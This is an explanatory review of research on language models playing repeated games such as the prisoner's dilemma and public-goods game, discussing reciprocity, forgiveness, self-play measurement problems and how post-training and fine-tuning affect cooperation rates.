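# Fine-tuning elicitation of cooperation in language models playing repeated games

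## What are the games, and what counts as reciprocity or forgiveness?

Researchers study cooperation between language models by having them play repeated games, mainly the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the public-goods game. In both games, a player gains by defecting in any single round, but all players gain over many rounds by cooperating. Some models still defect, or stop cooperating permanently after a partner's first defection, and a short fine-tuning run (further training on a small set of examples) can restore their cooperation. This raises the question of whether the models could already cooperate before the run or learned to do so from it.

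In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), copies of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, played a public-goods game in which each copy could see the last 80 rounds. The copies cooperated in 50.3% of their decisions. After a little training on reasoning about the long run, they cooperated in 99.9%. This doesn't establish that the model recovered a cooperative ability, because every player was the same model (a set-up called self-play), and several different strategies could score near 100% in self-play. A player might answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection, cooperate only until someone defects and then never again, or cooperate whatever the others do. We need to know which of these abilities is in question before asking whether it was latent, which is itself a contested notion.

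### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. The table gives a player's points for one round.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Player defects | 5 | 1 |

These payoffs are the most common in the literature, according to *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (2024), though others would work. A player scores more by defecting whatever the partner does: 5 points rather than 3 against a cooperator, and 1 rather than 0 against a defector. But if both players defect for this reason, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. Taking turns exploiting each other is also worse than mutual cooperation, because it gives each player an average of 2.5 points per round.

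In a repeated game, a player can respond to a defection in the next round. How much this matters depends on how the game ends. If both players know that round ten is the last, their choices in it can't affect any later round, so both should defect. But then nothing they do in round nine can affect round ten, so they should defect in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives this argument along with considerable doubts about it, since people in long games of known length mostly ignore it until the last few rounds. Language models do not follow it either. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) told five commercial models that their game would last exactly ten rounds. The models' cooperation rates (the share of decisions in which a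 player takes the cooperative action) ranged from 27% to 91%, depending on the model and the scale of the payoffs.

A cleaner design leaves the end open. After each round the game continues with some probability d. Suppose now that each player threatens to defect for ever after the other's first defection. A player who keeps cooperating can expect

3 + 3d + 3d² + … = 3/(1 − d)

points in total. A player who defects now gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round:

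5 + d + d² + … = 5 + d/(1 − d).

Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − d) + d, which comes to

d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The defector gains 2 points once and loses 2 points in every round that follows, so the threat works if the players can expect at least one more round. Liu and colleagues told their models that the chance of another round was very high, 99% in the standard setting, which gives an average of 99 further rounds. With the payoffs above, a defector who ended all cooperation would gain 2 points and then lose 198 on average.

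When this condition holds, mutual cooperation is stable, but the players may not reach it. Always defecting is also a best reply to a partner who always defects, whatever the value of d. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the folk theorem shows that for any share of rounds from none to all, some pair of strategies that are best replies to each other produces mutual cooperation in that share. So a model that defects against copies of itself, even with a 99% chance of another round, may understand the game and be choosing its best reply to what its partner is doing.

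### The public-goods game

The public-goods game extends the same conflict to a group. Three players each have one unit and either keep it or put it into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among all three players, whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes, the pool grows from 3 to 4.5 and each player ends with 1.5, compared with 1 if nobody contributes. If only one player keeps its unit, the other two contributions grow from 2 to 3 and each player receives 1 from the pool, so the free-rider ends with 2 and each contributor with 1.

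Each unit in the pool returns half a unit to its giver and half a unit to each of the others, so the giver always loses 0.5 on balance. In *CoopShift*, a follow-up to *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) vary the returned fraction, which they call the marginal per-capita return, between 0.4 and 0.8. The lower it is, the more a giver loses by contributing. With a return of one half, the threat never to contribute again after any free-riding works under the same condition as before, since (2 − 1.5)/(2 − 1) is again 1/2.

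The rewards that Liu and colleagues report for Mistral-7B and the other models in *The Memory Curse* fit this example. They run from 1.00, where nobody contributes, to 1.50, where everybody does. In such a game the average reward is 1 plus half the cooperation rate, so a table of rewards adds no information to the cooperation rate. Neither measures how the players respond to one another.

Reciprocity is also harder to target in groups. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can withhold cooperation from the one partner who defected. In a group of three, a player who stops contributing to punish a free-rider also punishes the third player, who did nothing wrong and may well retaliate. Copying "the partner's last move" also has no obvious meaning when one of the others contributed and the other did not, so the strategies below are easiest to state for two players.

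### Four strategies

A strategy is a rule that determines a player's next move from the moves so far. Four strategies matter here, and all of them start by cooperating.

An *always cooperate* player cooperates whatever the partner does. A *tit-for-tat* player copies the partner's last move. This rule won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. A *generous tit-for-tat* player does the same, except that it answers some fraction of the partner's defections, here one in three, with cooperation. A *grim trigger* player cooperates until the partner first defects, then defects for the rest of the game. The first three rules depend on the partner's last move at most, while grim trigger depends on the partner's whole record.

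The forgiveness rate is one in three because a player could gain by occasionally defecting against a more forgiving partner, at least in a game with no known end. Suppose a player defects once against a generous partner and then goes back to cooperating. The defection earns 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. In the next round the partner retaliates with probability 1 − g, where g is the rate of forgiveness. If it does, the player, who is now cooperating, gets 0 instead of 3. The expected loss is therefore 3(1 − g), which equals the gain when g = 1/3.

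The philosopher Patrick Grim (1996), in *Spatialization and greater generosity in the stochastic Prisoner's Dilemma*, reports the same figure from simulations by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, in which populations of players who sometimes erred evolved towards forgiving a third of defections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 25% for these payoffs, but its own formula yields 1/3. The rate changes with the payoffs. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, use a rate of about two thirds for a game in which a player gives up 1 point to give the partner 3. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), which pits language models against fixed programs, uses a generous tit-for-tat program that forgives one defection in ten. Experiments with "generous tit-for-tat"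 can therefore use quite different forgiveness rates, so it is worth checking the rate in each one.

Tit-for-tat punishes defection more mildly than grim trigger. It retaliates only once against a player who defects once, so that player loses 3 points in the next round, if there is one. To offset the gain of 2 from defecting, the continuation probability d must satisfy 3d ≥ 2, so it must be at least 2/3, compared with 1/2 for grim trigger. A probability of 99% easily meets both conditions.

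Reciprocity means making one's own cooperation depend on whether the partner has cooperated. Tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat and grim trigger all do this, but always cooperate does not. Forgiveness means returning to cooperation after the partner has defected, and it covers two behaviors that do not always occur together in experiments. The first is resuming cooperation once the partner cooperates again, which is why Axelrod counted tit-for-tat as forgiving. The second is cooperating after a defection without waiting for the partner to cooperate first. Generous tit-for-tat does the first and sometimes the second, while grim trigger does neither. Always cooperate can be called forgiving only loosely, because it never stops cooperating and so cannot return to it.

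### Why self-play hides the difference

When a strategy plays a copy of itself and neither player makes mistakes, both cooperate in the first round. Neither then has a defection to respond to, so both keep cooperating until the end. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) makes this observation about tit-for-tat and grim trigger, and it holds for all four strategies, so each scores 100%. The strategies differ only in how they respond to a defection, so these games can't distinguish them, even over 500 rounds.

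This problem also arises when the players are not exact copies of each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that tit-for-tat cannot distinguish between any two partners that never defect first. Neither can any other player that never defects first. One of the players has to defect before we can see how the other responds to defection.

When a model's cooperation rate in self-play is below 100%, the record contains defections, and one can look at what followed them. But the rate is still hard to attribute to one player, because a reciprocal player's rate depends on its partner's, and in self-play any change to the model also changes the partner. Liu, Du and colleagues note in *CoopShift* that this applies to their own comparisons, since swapping in a model from a different stage of training replaces the player under study, its partners and the history they produce together.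 If training raises a model's rate from 50% to 99%, the model may have become more willing to cooperate with a given partner, or it may respond to a partner's moves exactly as before and only open more cooperatively, so that there is less to retaliate for.

### What errors do

One remedy is to add action errors, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, like many before them, do in their simulations. With some probability, a player takes an action other than the one it intended, and its partner sees only the action taken. Here each intended move flips with probability e = 0.05, the same error rate that Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) use in their simulations in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*.

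The long-run cooperation rate in self-play, x, then follows from a line of algebra for any of the strategies that look back one round. After the partner cooperates, each of these players means to cooperate and does so with probability 1 − e. After the partner defects, it cooperates with some probability q, errors included. In the long run the partner cooperates in a share x of rounds and defects in the rest, and since the players are copies, the player's own rate is x as well:

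x = (1 − e)x + q(1 − x), and so x = q/(q + e).

A tit-for-tat player intends to defect after every defection and cooperates only by mistake, so q = 0.05 and x = 0.05/0.10 = 50%. A generous tit-for-tat player intends to cooperate after a third of defections, and random errors reverse some of these choices, so q = (1/3)(0.95) + (2/3)(0.05) = 0.35 and x = 0.35/0.40 = 87.5%. For always cooperate, q is 0.95 and x is 95%. Grim gives a more general formula for two players with different rules, which reduces to this one when the rules are the same.

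Grim trigger needs separate treatment because it responds to the whole history of play. The chance that neither player slips in a given round is 0.95², or about 90%, so the first slip comes in about the tenth round on average. The partner then defects for good, which makes the player who slipped do the same. After that, both cooperate only by mistake, so their long-run cooperation rate is close to 5%. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues observe that such a pair cannot recover from a single defection.

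Since q equals e for tit-for-tat, the error rate cancels out, and two tit-for-tat players end up cooperating 50% of the time whether they slip once in twenty moves or once in a thousand. Their average payoff falls from 3 points a round to 2.25, which is what two players would get by tossing coins. A pair of generous players with 5% errors still gets about 2.86. A cooperation rate near 50% in a two-player game therefore fits a pair of strict reciprocators as well as a pair with no strategy. If training raises such a model's rate to 100%, it may have added a strategy or destroyed existing reciprocity, and the cooperation rate alone isn't enough to tell which.

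These are long-run figures, and play can take many rounds to approach them. For tit-for-tat, the distance from 50% shrinks by a fraction 2e each round, which is 10% when e is 0.05 but only 0.2% when e is 0.001. At 0.2% a round, it takes about 350 rounds to halve. Short games make the strategies harder to tell apart because few errors have had time to do damage. Over the first ten rounds with 5% errors, always cooperate averages 95% cooperation, generous tit-for-tat 89%, tit-for-tat 79% and grim trigger 67%, so all four would pass for cooperative players. Language models also make errors of their own, at a rate the experimenters don't set. Liu and colleagues flipped no moves in *The Memory Curse*, but they sampled the models' answers with some randomness, and they describe stray defections setting off retaliation that stayed visible in the models' prompts for many rounds.

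Adding errors to the game is not enough to measure forgiveness. Under noise, always cooperate scores highest of the four strategies, even though it is the only one with no reciprocity. Ranking models' forgiveness by how much they cooperate in noisy self-play would therefore put unconditional cooperators at the top.

### Partners that defect, and partners that come back

The other remedy is to replace the copy with a program whose behaviour the experimenter controls. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* uses thirteen fixed programs in its cooperation games, including always defect, grim trigger, tit-for-tat and its generous variant. The paper's stated reason is that every model then faces the same opponent rules, and no opponent adapts to the model in ways that would confuse the comparison.

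Against a program that always defects, and with no errors, the strategies cooperate at three different rates after the opening round. Always cooperate does so in 100% of rounds and earns nothing, while its partner earns 5 points a round. Generous tit-for-tat cooperates in 33% of rounds, so its partner averages about 2.3 points, less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger both cooperate in 0%. Ten rounds are enough to distinguish most of these strategies, because a generous player has less than a 2% chance of going ten rounds without forgiving a defection. But no number of rounds will distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger here, because a constant defector never cooperates, so the player never has to decide whether to resume cooperating in response.

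Testing forgiveness requires a partner that returns to cooperation. The simplest script has the partner cooperate, defect once, and cooperate from then on. A tit-for-tat player retaliates once and then cooperates for the rest of the game, while a grim trigger player defects for the rest of it. A neater test uses suspicious tit-for-tat, one of the thirteen programs just mentioned, which defects in the first round and then copies the player's last move. Against a player that always cooperates, it cooperates from the second round on. Tit-for-tat ends up taking turns defecting with it, and so cooperates half the time for as long as the game lasts. Generous tit-for-tat falls into the same pattern but has a one-in-three chance of breaking it every second round, and on average does so by the sixth round. Grim trigger cooperates only in the first round.

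| Strategy | Self-play, no errors | Self-play, 5% errors | Constant defector | Suspicious tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 100% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Generous tit-for-tat (one in three) | 100% | 87.5% | 33% | 100%, after a few rounds |
| Tit-for-tat | 100% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Grim trigger | 100% | about 5% | 0% | 0% |

*Long-run cooperation rates. The last two columns leave out the opening move and assume no errors.*

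To show that training recovered reciprocity, an experimenter needs to test the model with a partner that defects. To show that it recovered forgiveness, the experimenter needs evidence of reciprocity as well as games with errors or a partner that defects and then returns to cooperation. Without the evidence of reciprocity, the "forgiving" model may simply be one that never withholds cooperation. The experimenter should also run the same tests before training, because "recovered" describes a change in the model's behavior.

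Whether a language model appears forgiving can depend on the history length, which is the number of past rounds it can see when it chooses. Suppose a model defects whenever it can see a defection by its partner. If the partner defects once and then cooperates, the model defects for 80 rounds with a history length of 80 but for only two rounds with a history length of 2, even though its rule is the same. Liu and colleagues, who varied the history length from 0 to 80, describe short recall as working like forgiveness, and it does have the same effect. But a return to cooperation is evidence of a forgiving disposition only if the model can still see the defection when it cooperates again.

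### Measuring reciprocity from a record of play

Without a scripted partner, a record of ordinary play can still give a rough measure of reciprocity. Han and colleagues define reciprocity as the difference between how often a player cooperates after its partner cooperated and how often it does so after its partner defected, averaged over the player's own previous move. Tit-for-tat scores 1 on this measure, generous tit-for-tat 2/3 and always cooperate 0. They also measure persistence, the tendency to repeat one's own last move. They warn against measuring reciprocity, as some researchers do, by comparing how often a player cooperates after rounds in which only it cooperated with how often it does so after rounds in which only its partner cooperated. That difference equals persistence minus reciprocity, so a player with strong habits can seem averse to reciprocating even if it reciprocates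 a fair amount.

All five of Han and colleagues' commercial models, each playing a copy of itself, followed their own last move more than their partner's. Reciprocity was positive in four of the models and negative in Qwen3 235B-A22B. A high cooperation rate in self-play may therefore reflect repetition, since a player that happens to open with cooperation and mainly repeats its own moves will usually keep cooperating. Han and colleagues interpret such results cautiously because ten rounds of play often fit several textbook rules at once. Nearly 95% of the games they labelled as tit-for-tat matched it only approximately and fitted none of their four textbook rules exactly.

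The measure can show reciprocity where there is none, however much data is collected. Suppose two players ignore each other and both drift from cooperation to defection over the game. Most of the partner's cooperative moves then fall in the early rounds, when the player was cooperating anyway, and most of its defections fall late, so the players appear to reciprocate. Pairing the player with a program that defects on a schedule set by the experimenter breaks the link between the partner's moves and the stage of the game. The measure also cannot be computed when cooperation is unbroken, because there are no rounds after a defection to compare with the others. If training produces full cooperation in self-play, the self-play record therefore cannot show whether the model learned to reciprocate or to cooperate unconditionally.

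### Pretraining, post-training and adapters

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. All later training is called post-training. In *CoopShift*, Liu, Du and colleagues distinguish two steps of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate demonstrations of good answers, and a later step that adjusts the model towards answers that people prefer or that earn a reward. Either step can change all of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, or leave them fixed and train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. The usual kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two thin tables of weights to a large one. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, nearly 17 million in all, an adapter of rank 8 (each thin table being 8 numbers wide) trains about 65,000,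 or 0.4%. An adapter's size limits how complicated a behaviour it can teach, but "always cooperate" is simple, so the adapter's small size doesn't show that it only brings out what the model could already do.

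## When do language models stop cooperating?

Many models never stop cooperating. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on four repeated games, and five of the seven cooperated in nearly every round of the prisoner's dilemma once they could see a single past round. Whether models stopped cooperating depended on the game, how much of its history they could see, and their training.

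Most of this evidence comes from small or fairly old models. The seven models in *The Memory Curse* have 7 to 120 billion parameters, those in *CoopShift* have 1.7 to 8 billion, and the commercial models named below date from 2024 and early 2025. None of these studies tests a model released in 2026, so the failures and successes they report may not carry over to the strongest current models.

### How cooperation decays as the record grows

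Liu and colleagues had two or three copies of a model play each other for up to 500 rounds, three times at each of nine history lengths. They stated the 99% chance of another round in the prompt, told the model to maximize its total payoff in the long run, and asked it to write brief reasoning before choosing.

Two of the games are new here. In the traveler's dilemma, each player claims 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims are equal, each player gets the amount claimed. If they differ, both players get the lower amount, and then the lower claimant gains 2 points and the higher claimant loses 2. Claiming 4 against a 5 therefore earns 6 points rather than 5, and undercutting a 4 or a 3 by one point also earns one point more than matching it. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation. In the trust game, two cooperators get 10 points each and two defectors get 4 each. One of the players can get 20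 by defecting on a cooperating partner, who then gets nothing. The other player has no reason to defect on a cooperator, because it would get 6 rather than 10.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92 → 21 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
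| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |

*Cooperation rates in percent with 2 visible rounds and with 80, from Liu and colleagues.*

Cooperation fell with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate fell from 92.1% with two visible rounds to 20.6% with 80. In the other ten combinations, the rate stayed above 90% at every history length of two or more rounds. A model's size doesn't determine whether its cooperation falls. With 80 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma but in only 7.3% of its decisions in the trust game.

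The count of 18 includes quite different results. Mistral-7B's cooperation rate fell only slightly in the trust game, from 37.8% to 34.8%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's fell from 88.9% to 8.0% in the traveler's dilemma, but its average reward fell only from 4.85 to 3.97, about what two players earn by both claiming 4. It had settled one step below full cooperation, whereas GPT-OSS-20B, with a reward of 2.17, had dropped nearly to the lowest claim. Some of the averages also don't resemble any individual run. With 40 visible rounds, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34.2% in the traveler's dilemma with a standard deviation of 46.6 points over three runs, as would happen if it cooperated almost throughout one run and hardly at all in the other two.

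Most models defected when they could see no previous rounds, which is reasonable because a partner that can't remember a move can't reward or punish it. Showing one to three rounds raised cooperation sharply in most settings. In the 18 settings where cooperation declined, showing more rounds then gradually erased that gain.

### Length or content?

Liu and colleagues tested whether models cooperate less with a longer history because they handle long prompts badly. In the trust game, they kept 80 rounds in view but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated. Cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4% in Llama-3.3-70B, from 2.2% to 87.9% in Llama-4-Scout, and from 9.5% to 84.0% in Gemma-3-12B, but it reached only 36.3% in GPT-OSS-20B and 45.4% in Mistral-7B. Cooperation fell again when the researchers restored real rounds, and with 40 of them Gemma and Llama-4-Scout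 were back at about 11%. The number of visible rounds was the same throughout, so length can't explain the difference.

Inventing cooperative rounds raised cooperation more than hiding old defections did. Cutting the history to two rounds, which also hides the defections, left Llama-3.3-70B at 50.8% cooperation and Gemma at 51.2%. The invented rounds added another 47 and 33 points, respectively. A reciprocating player might well respond this way, since it would have some reason to trust a partner that had cooperated for 78 rounds. But the invented rounds also changed the record of the model's own moves. The commercial models that Han and colleagues tested followed their own last move more than their partner's, and a model with that habit would cooperate here too, regardless of how it judged its partner. Editing only the partner's moves would separate the two explanations.

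In the traveler's dilemma, the researchers compared the effects of two invented records of play. One was wholly cooperative, and the other included rounds of the lowest claims, in proportion to how the models had actually played. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 41.8% of its decisions after the cooperative record and 3.1% after the mixed one, and Mistral-7B in 52.4% and 28.8%. Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout cooperated in about 100% of their decisions with either record. With record length held fixed, visible defection therefore reduced cooperation in some models but not in others.

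In the trust game, Liu and colleagues also paired a copy of each model given two rounds of history with a copy given 80. The copy with the longer history cooperated less in all five models they tested, by 10 to 28 points. Player 1 always had the short history, and the two roles have different payoffs, so the roles may explain some of the gap. In the public-goods game, which has no such roles, one short-history copy played with two long-history copies. For GPT-OSS-20B, the short-history copy contributed 37.7% of the time and the long-history copies 5.0%. The gap was 22 points for Mistral-7B, 5 for Gemma and almost zero for the two Llama models.

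### Does written reasoning do the damage?

Liu and colleagues reran all the games with a prompt that asked only for an action, with no reasoning. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation rose from 6.9% to 100% for Llama-3.3-70B in the trust game, from 8.0% to 85.2% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the traveler's dilemma, and from 50.3% to 100% for Mistral-7B in the public-goods game. Across the 28 combinations, removing the reasoning raised cooperation by more than ten percentage points in eight and lowered it by more than ten in two. One of the two decreases was Gemma's, from 53.0% to zero in the public-goods game.

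The cooperation rates only partly support the idea that these models are forgiving by default and that written reasoning makes them less so. Without written reasoning, many of the rates are close to 0% or 100%. Gemma, with 80 rounds in view, always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the traveler's dilemma and almost never in the other two games. A pair scores 100% if neither player ever defects, so removing the reasoning may have prevented the first defection without changing how the models respond to one.

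Two results at exactly three visible rounds are odd. Gemma's contributions in the public-goods game jump from zero to 79.2%, and Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the trust game drops from 100% to 60.9%. Both are much closer to the models' rates with reasoning, and some of those runs may have used the wrong prompt. The comparison at 80 rounds doesn't depend on them.

In GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning traces, words such as "trust" and "mutual" became 57% rarer when the model could see 80 past rounds instead of 2, while words such as "betray" and "risk" became only slightly rarer. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a weaker intent to cooperate rather than greater suspicion, and they later tested the idea by training an adapter on forward-looking reasoning. The word counts alone are weak evidence of a cause. A model describing a game in which nobody cooperates has less cooperation to write about, so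 the collapse in cooperation could have caused the change in vocabulary.

In one trace from the trust game, Gemma was shown two rounds of history and proposed switching to cooperation to break a run of defections, even at the risk of a bad round. In another, at round 256 with 80 rounds shown, it gave its partner's constant defection as the reason not to change its play. Defecting is the best reply to a partner that always defects, but this partner was another copy of Gemma, shown an equally long record of defection.

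### What post-training changes

All seven models in that study had already been through post-training. *CoopShift* compares the stages of training across 21 models from seven lineages. Each lineage consists of a pretrained model, a version trained on demonstrations, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards, all released by their developers. Copies of each model played 200 rounds of seven games under 84 sets of payoffs, five times each, with access to either the last 2 rounds or the last 40. The prompt again stated a 99% chance of another round.

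Averaged over the six games with two actions, the longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the pretrained models, 8 points after demonstration training and 11 points after preference or reward training. Cooperation fell in every post-trained model, and in every lineage except InternLM2 it fell by more than in the pretrained version. Most of the extra decline was already present after demonstration training, when cooperation fell by an average of 6.9 points more than in the pretrained models. With only seven lineages, the size of that difference is uncertain (95% interval about 0.2 to 13.7 points), though its direction is fairly clear.

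The post-trained models also cooperated less overall. In the public-goods game with 40 visible rounds, the pretrained models contributed 57% to 60% of the time on average, depending on the payoffs, and the post-trained models 31% to 43%. One possible explanation for both results is that pretrained models learn to cooperate from human writing, and post-training suppresses this ability without removing it. If so, fine-tuning a small adapter could recover it.

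### Did post-training hide a cooperative ability?

The pretrained models' cooperation looks less impressive because it responds little to the return on contributing. Liu and colleagues lowered the return on a contributed unit from 0.8 to 0.4, which triples the player's net loss on each unit. On a straight-line fit, the pretrained models' contributions fell by only 2.9 points across that range, compared with 9.8 after demonstration training and 10.5 after preference or reward training. A player that picks at random, or always picks the same label, would also be insensitive to the return.

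The average of 57% to 60% also describes none of the seven pretrained models, as the figures for the separate lineages make plain.

| Lineage | Public goods: pretrained | Public goods: after demonstrations | Public goods: after preferences or rewards | Donation game: pretrained | Assurance game: pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 100 | 38 | 36 | 100 | 99 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 99 | 36 | 4 | 96 | 99 |
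| Llama/Tülu-3-8B | 98 | 38 | 30 | 89 | 99 |
| Mistral/Zephyr-7B | 48 | 54 | 89 | 48 | 73 |
| InternLM2-7B | 37 | 39 | 46 | 42 | 41 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 16 | 53 | 41 | 1 | 100 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 10 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 96 |

*Cooperation rates in percent with 40 visible rounds, averaged over the payoffs that Liu and colleagues tested in CoopShift.*

In the public-goods game, three pretrained models almost always contributed, whatever the payoffs, and they account for the whole average drop in contributions after post-training. In the other four lineages, average contributions rose from 28% to 38% after demonstration training and to 47% after preference or reward training. This result therefore doesn't show that post-training generally suppresses cooperation. The drop was more widespread in some other games, such as one about restraint in using a shared resource.

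The last two columns help distinguish models that understand the payoffs from models that act out of habit. In the donation game, donating gives points to the two other players but always loses the donor points in the current round. In the assurance game, joining a project earns more points than staying out if enough others join, so a purely selfish player who expects the others to join should join too. A model that understands the payoffs should therefore treat the two games differently. The pretrained models behind Nemotron-Cascade and OLMo-3 nearly always join and almost never donate. SmolLM2 nearly always cooperates in both games, and InternLM2 cooperates about 40% of the time in each.

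SmolLM2's claims in the traveler's dilemma suggest the same thing. The pretrained model cooperated more than 99% of the time in five other games, but its claims averaged only about 4 on a scale from 0 (the lowest allowed) to 100 (the highest). Always choosing the first action listed would produce both results. This explanation is a guess about the prompts, but it fits how *The Memory Curse* labels its actions, with cooperation first in the two-action games and the lowest claim first in the traveler's dilemma.

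The pretrained models that clearly distinguish the games hardly cooperate in the donation game, and those that cooperate there most reliably show little sign of distinguishing the games. Neither group displays a cooperative ability that post-training could have hidden. Insensitivity to the details of the game would also explain why longer histories barely affect some pretrained models. Cooperation by the pretrained SmolLM2 changed by 0.0 points between the two history lengths, as expected if the history didn't influence its choices. Part of what post-training adds may be sensitivity to the history, including past defections.

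The pretrained models' high average cooperation rate is not evidence of a latent ability that could be recovered. The models could still have that ability, though. They haven't been trained to follow instructions, and a long prompt of rules and payoffs may be a poor way to find out what they can do.

### Do the models care about the future?

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the prospect of later rounds, which is a selfish player's reason to cooperate, affects the models' choices. They gave the models scripted records and asked for one decision. One prompt described the round as the last. The other gave a 99% chance of another round and told the model to maximize its long-run points. In the public-goods game, average contributions were nearly the same in a final round (73.7%) and a continuing game (73.2%). In the shared-resource game, the prospect of more rounds raised restraint by 15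 points.

In a related test, the researchers showed or hid records from earlier public-goods games. In a continuing game, showing the records lowered contributions by 16 points in the demonstration-trained models and 22 points in those with preference or reward training. In a final round, when withholding a contribution can no longer influence later play, showing them still lowered contributions by an average of 16 and 12 points respectively, though results varied widely between lineages. The models' withdrawal therefore looks like a reaction to past behavior at least as much as a strategy for improving future behavior. This is discouraging for attempts to recover strategic reciprocity, though the models tested had at most 8 billion weights.

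Cooperation can also return without anybody training for it. One of the seven stages studied in the Nemotron-Cascade lineage rewards the model for obeying explicit constraints on its answers. After that stage, average cooperation in five games, with 40 rounds in view, rose from 38.6% to 53.1%. Before it, cooperation fell by 12.6 points as payoffs worsened, compared with 0.8 points afterward. The cooperation rate alone would not show that the model had become less responsive to payoffs.

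### Do reasoning models contribute less?

Two studies from 2025 found that models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated less. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public-goods game, using a prompt that set no goal. Each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, one of which let its members spend tokens to reward or punish each other. It then decided how much to contribute to its group's pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the members. If all seven joined the same group, each contributed token returned about 0.23 to its giver, compared with 0.5 in *The Memory Curse*.

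| Model | Average contribution (of 20) | Share of free-riding decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

*Results from Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. Free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The bottom five are reasoning models.*

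Each of the four ordinary models contributed more than any of the five reasoning models, and two of the reasoning models free-rode in most of their decisions. People in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average. But the ordinary and reasoning models differ in much more than reasoning, and the only comparison within a single model shows the opposite pattern, with o3-mini contributing more on average when it used more reasoning effort. That comparison is also weak, because the results for o3-mini at high effort, like those for o1-preview, come from a single run.

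The study also doesn't isolate the effect of writing out reasoning, since every copy had to justify its decision, whether or not it was a reasoning model. Llama-3.3-70B contributed nearly everything while writing justifications, but in the trust game in *The Memory Curse*, it defected in 93% of its decisions when it reasoned over 80 past rounds. Written reasoning evidently doesn't always affect cooperation the same way, even within one model.

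The design provides little evidence about reciprocity between individuals, because Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues shuffled the players' labels every round. No copy could identify a past free-rider, so it could respond to a particular player only by punishing or rewarding that player within the round. The language models mostly rewarded, whereas the human participants mostly punished.

The other study is Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025). Liu and colleagues cite it for the same finding, that reasoning models can cooperate less than other models and tend to make choices that are individually rational but collectively harmful. They also list it among studies whose games typically last ten rounds or fewer, which is too short to show the slow decline in cooperation that appears over hundreds of rounds.

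### Playing against other strategies

Nearly all of these results come from self-play, where a model and its partner share the same failures. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) instead entered language models in a prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 established strategies, from always defect to the many variants of tit-for-tat. Games either lasted 50 rounds, which the players knew in advance, or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. Every pairing played 20 times with the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

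The models did as well as the best classical strategies or better. They often settled into mutual cooperation with cooperative opponents and shifted towards defection against opponents that defected a lot. Self-play can't reveal this behavior, which is the best sign in these studies that some models reciprocate without special training. Singh and colleagues describe the models as nice, provocable and generous, meaning that they open with cooperation, retaliate when a partner defects, and sometimes forgive a defection.

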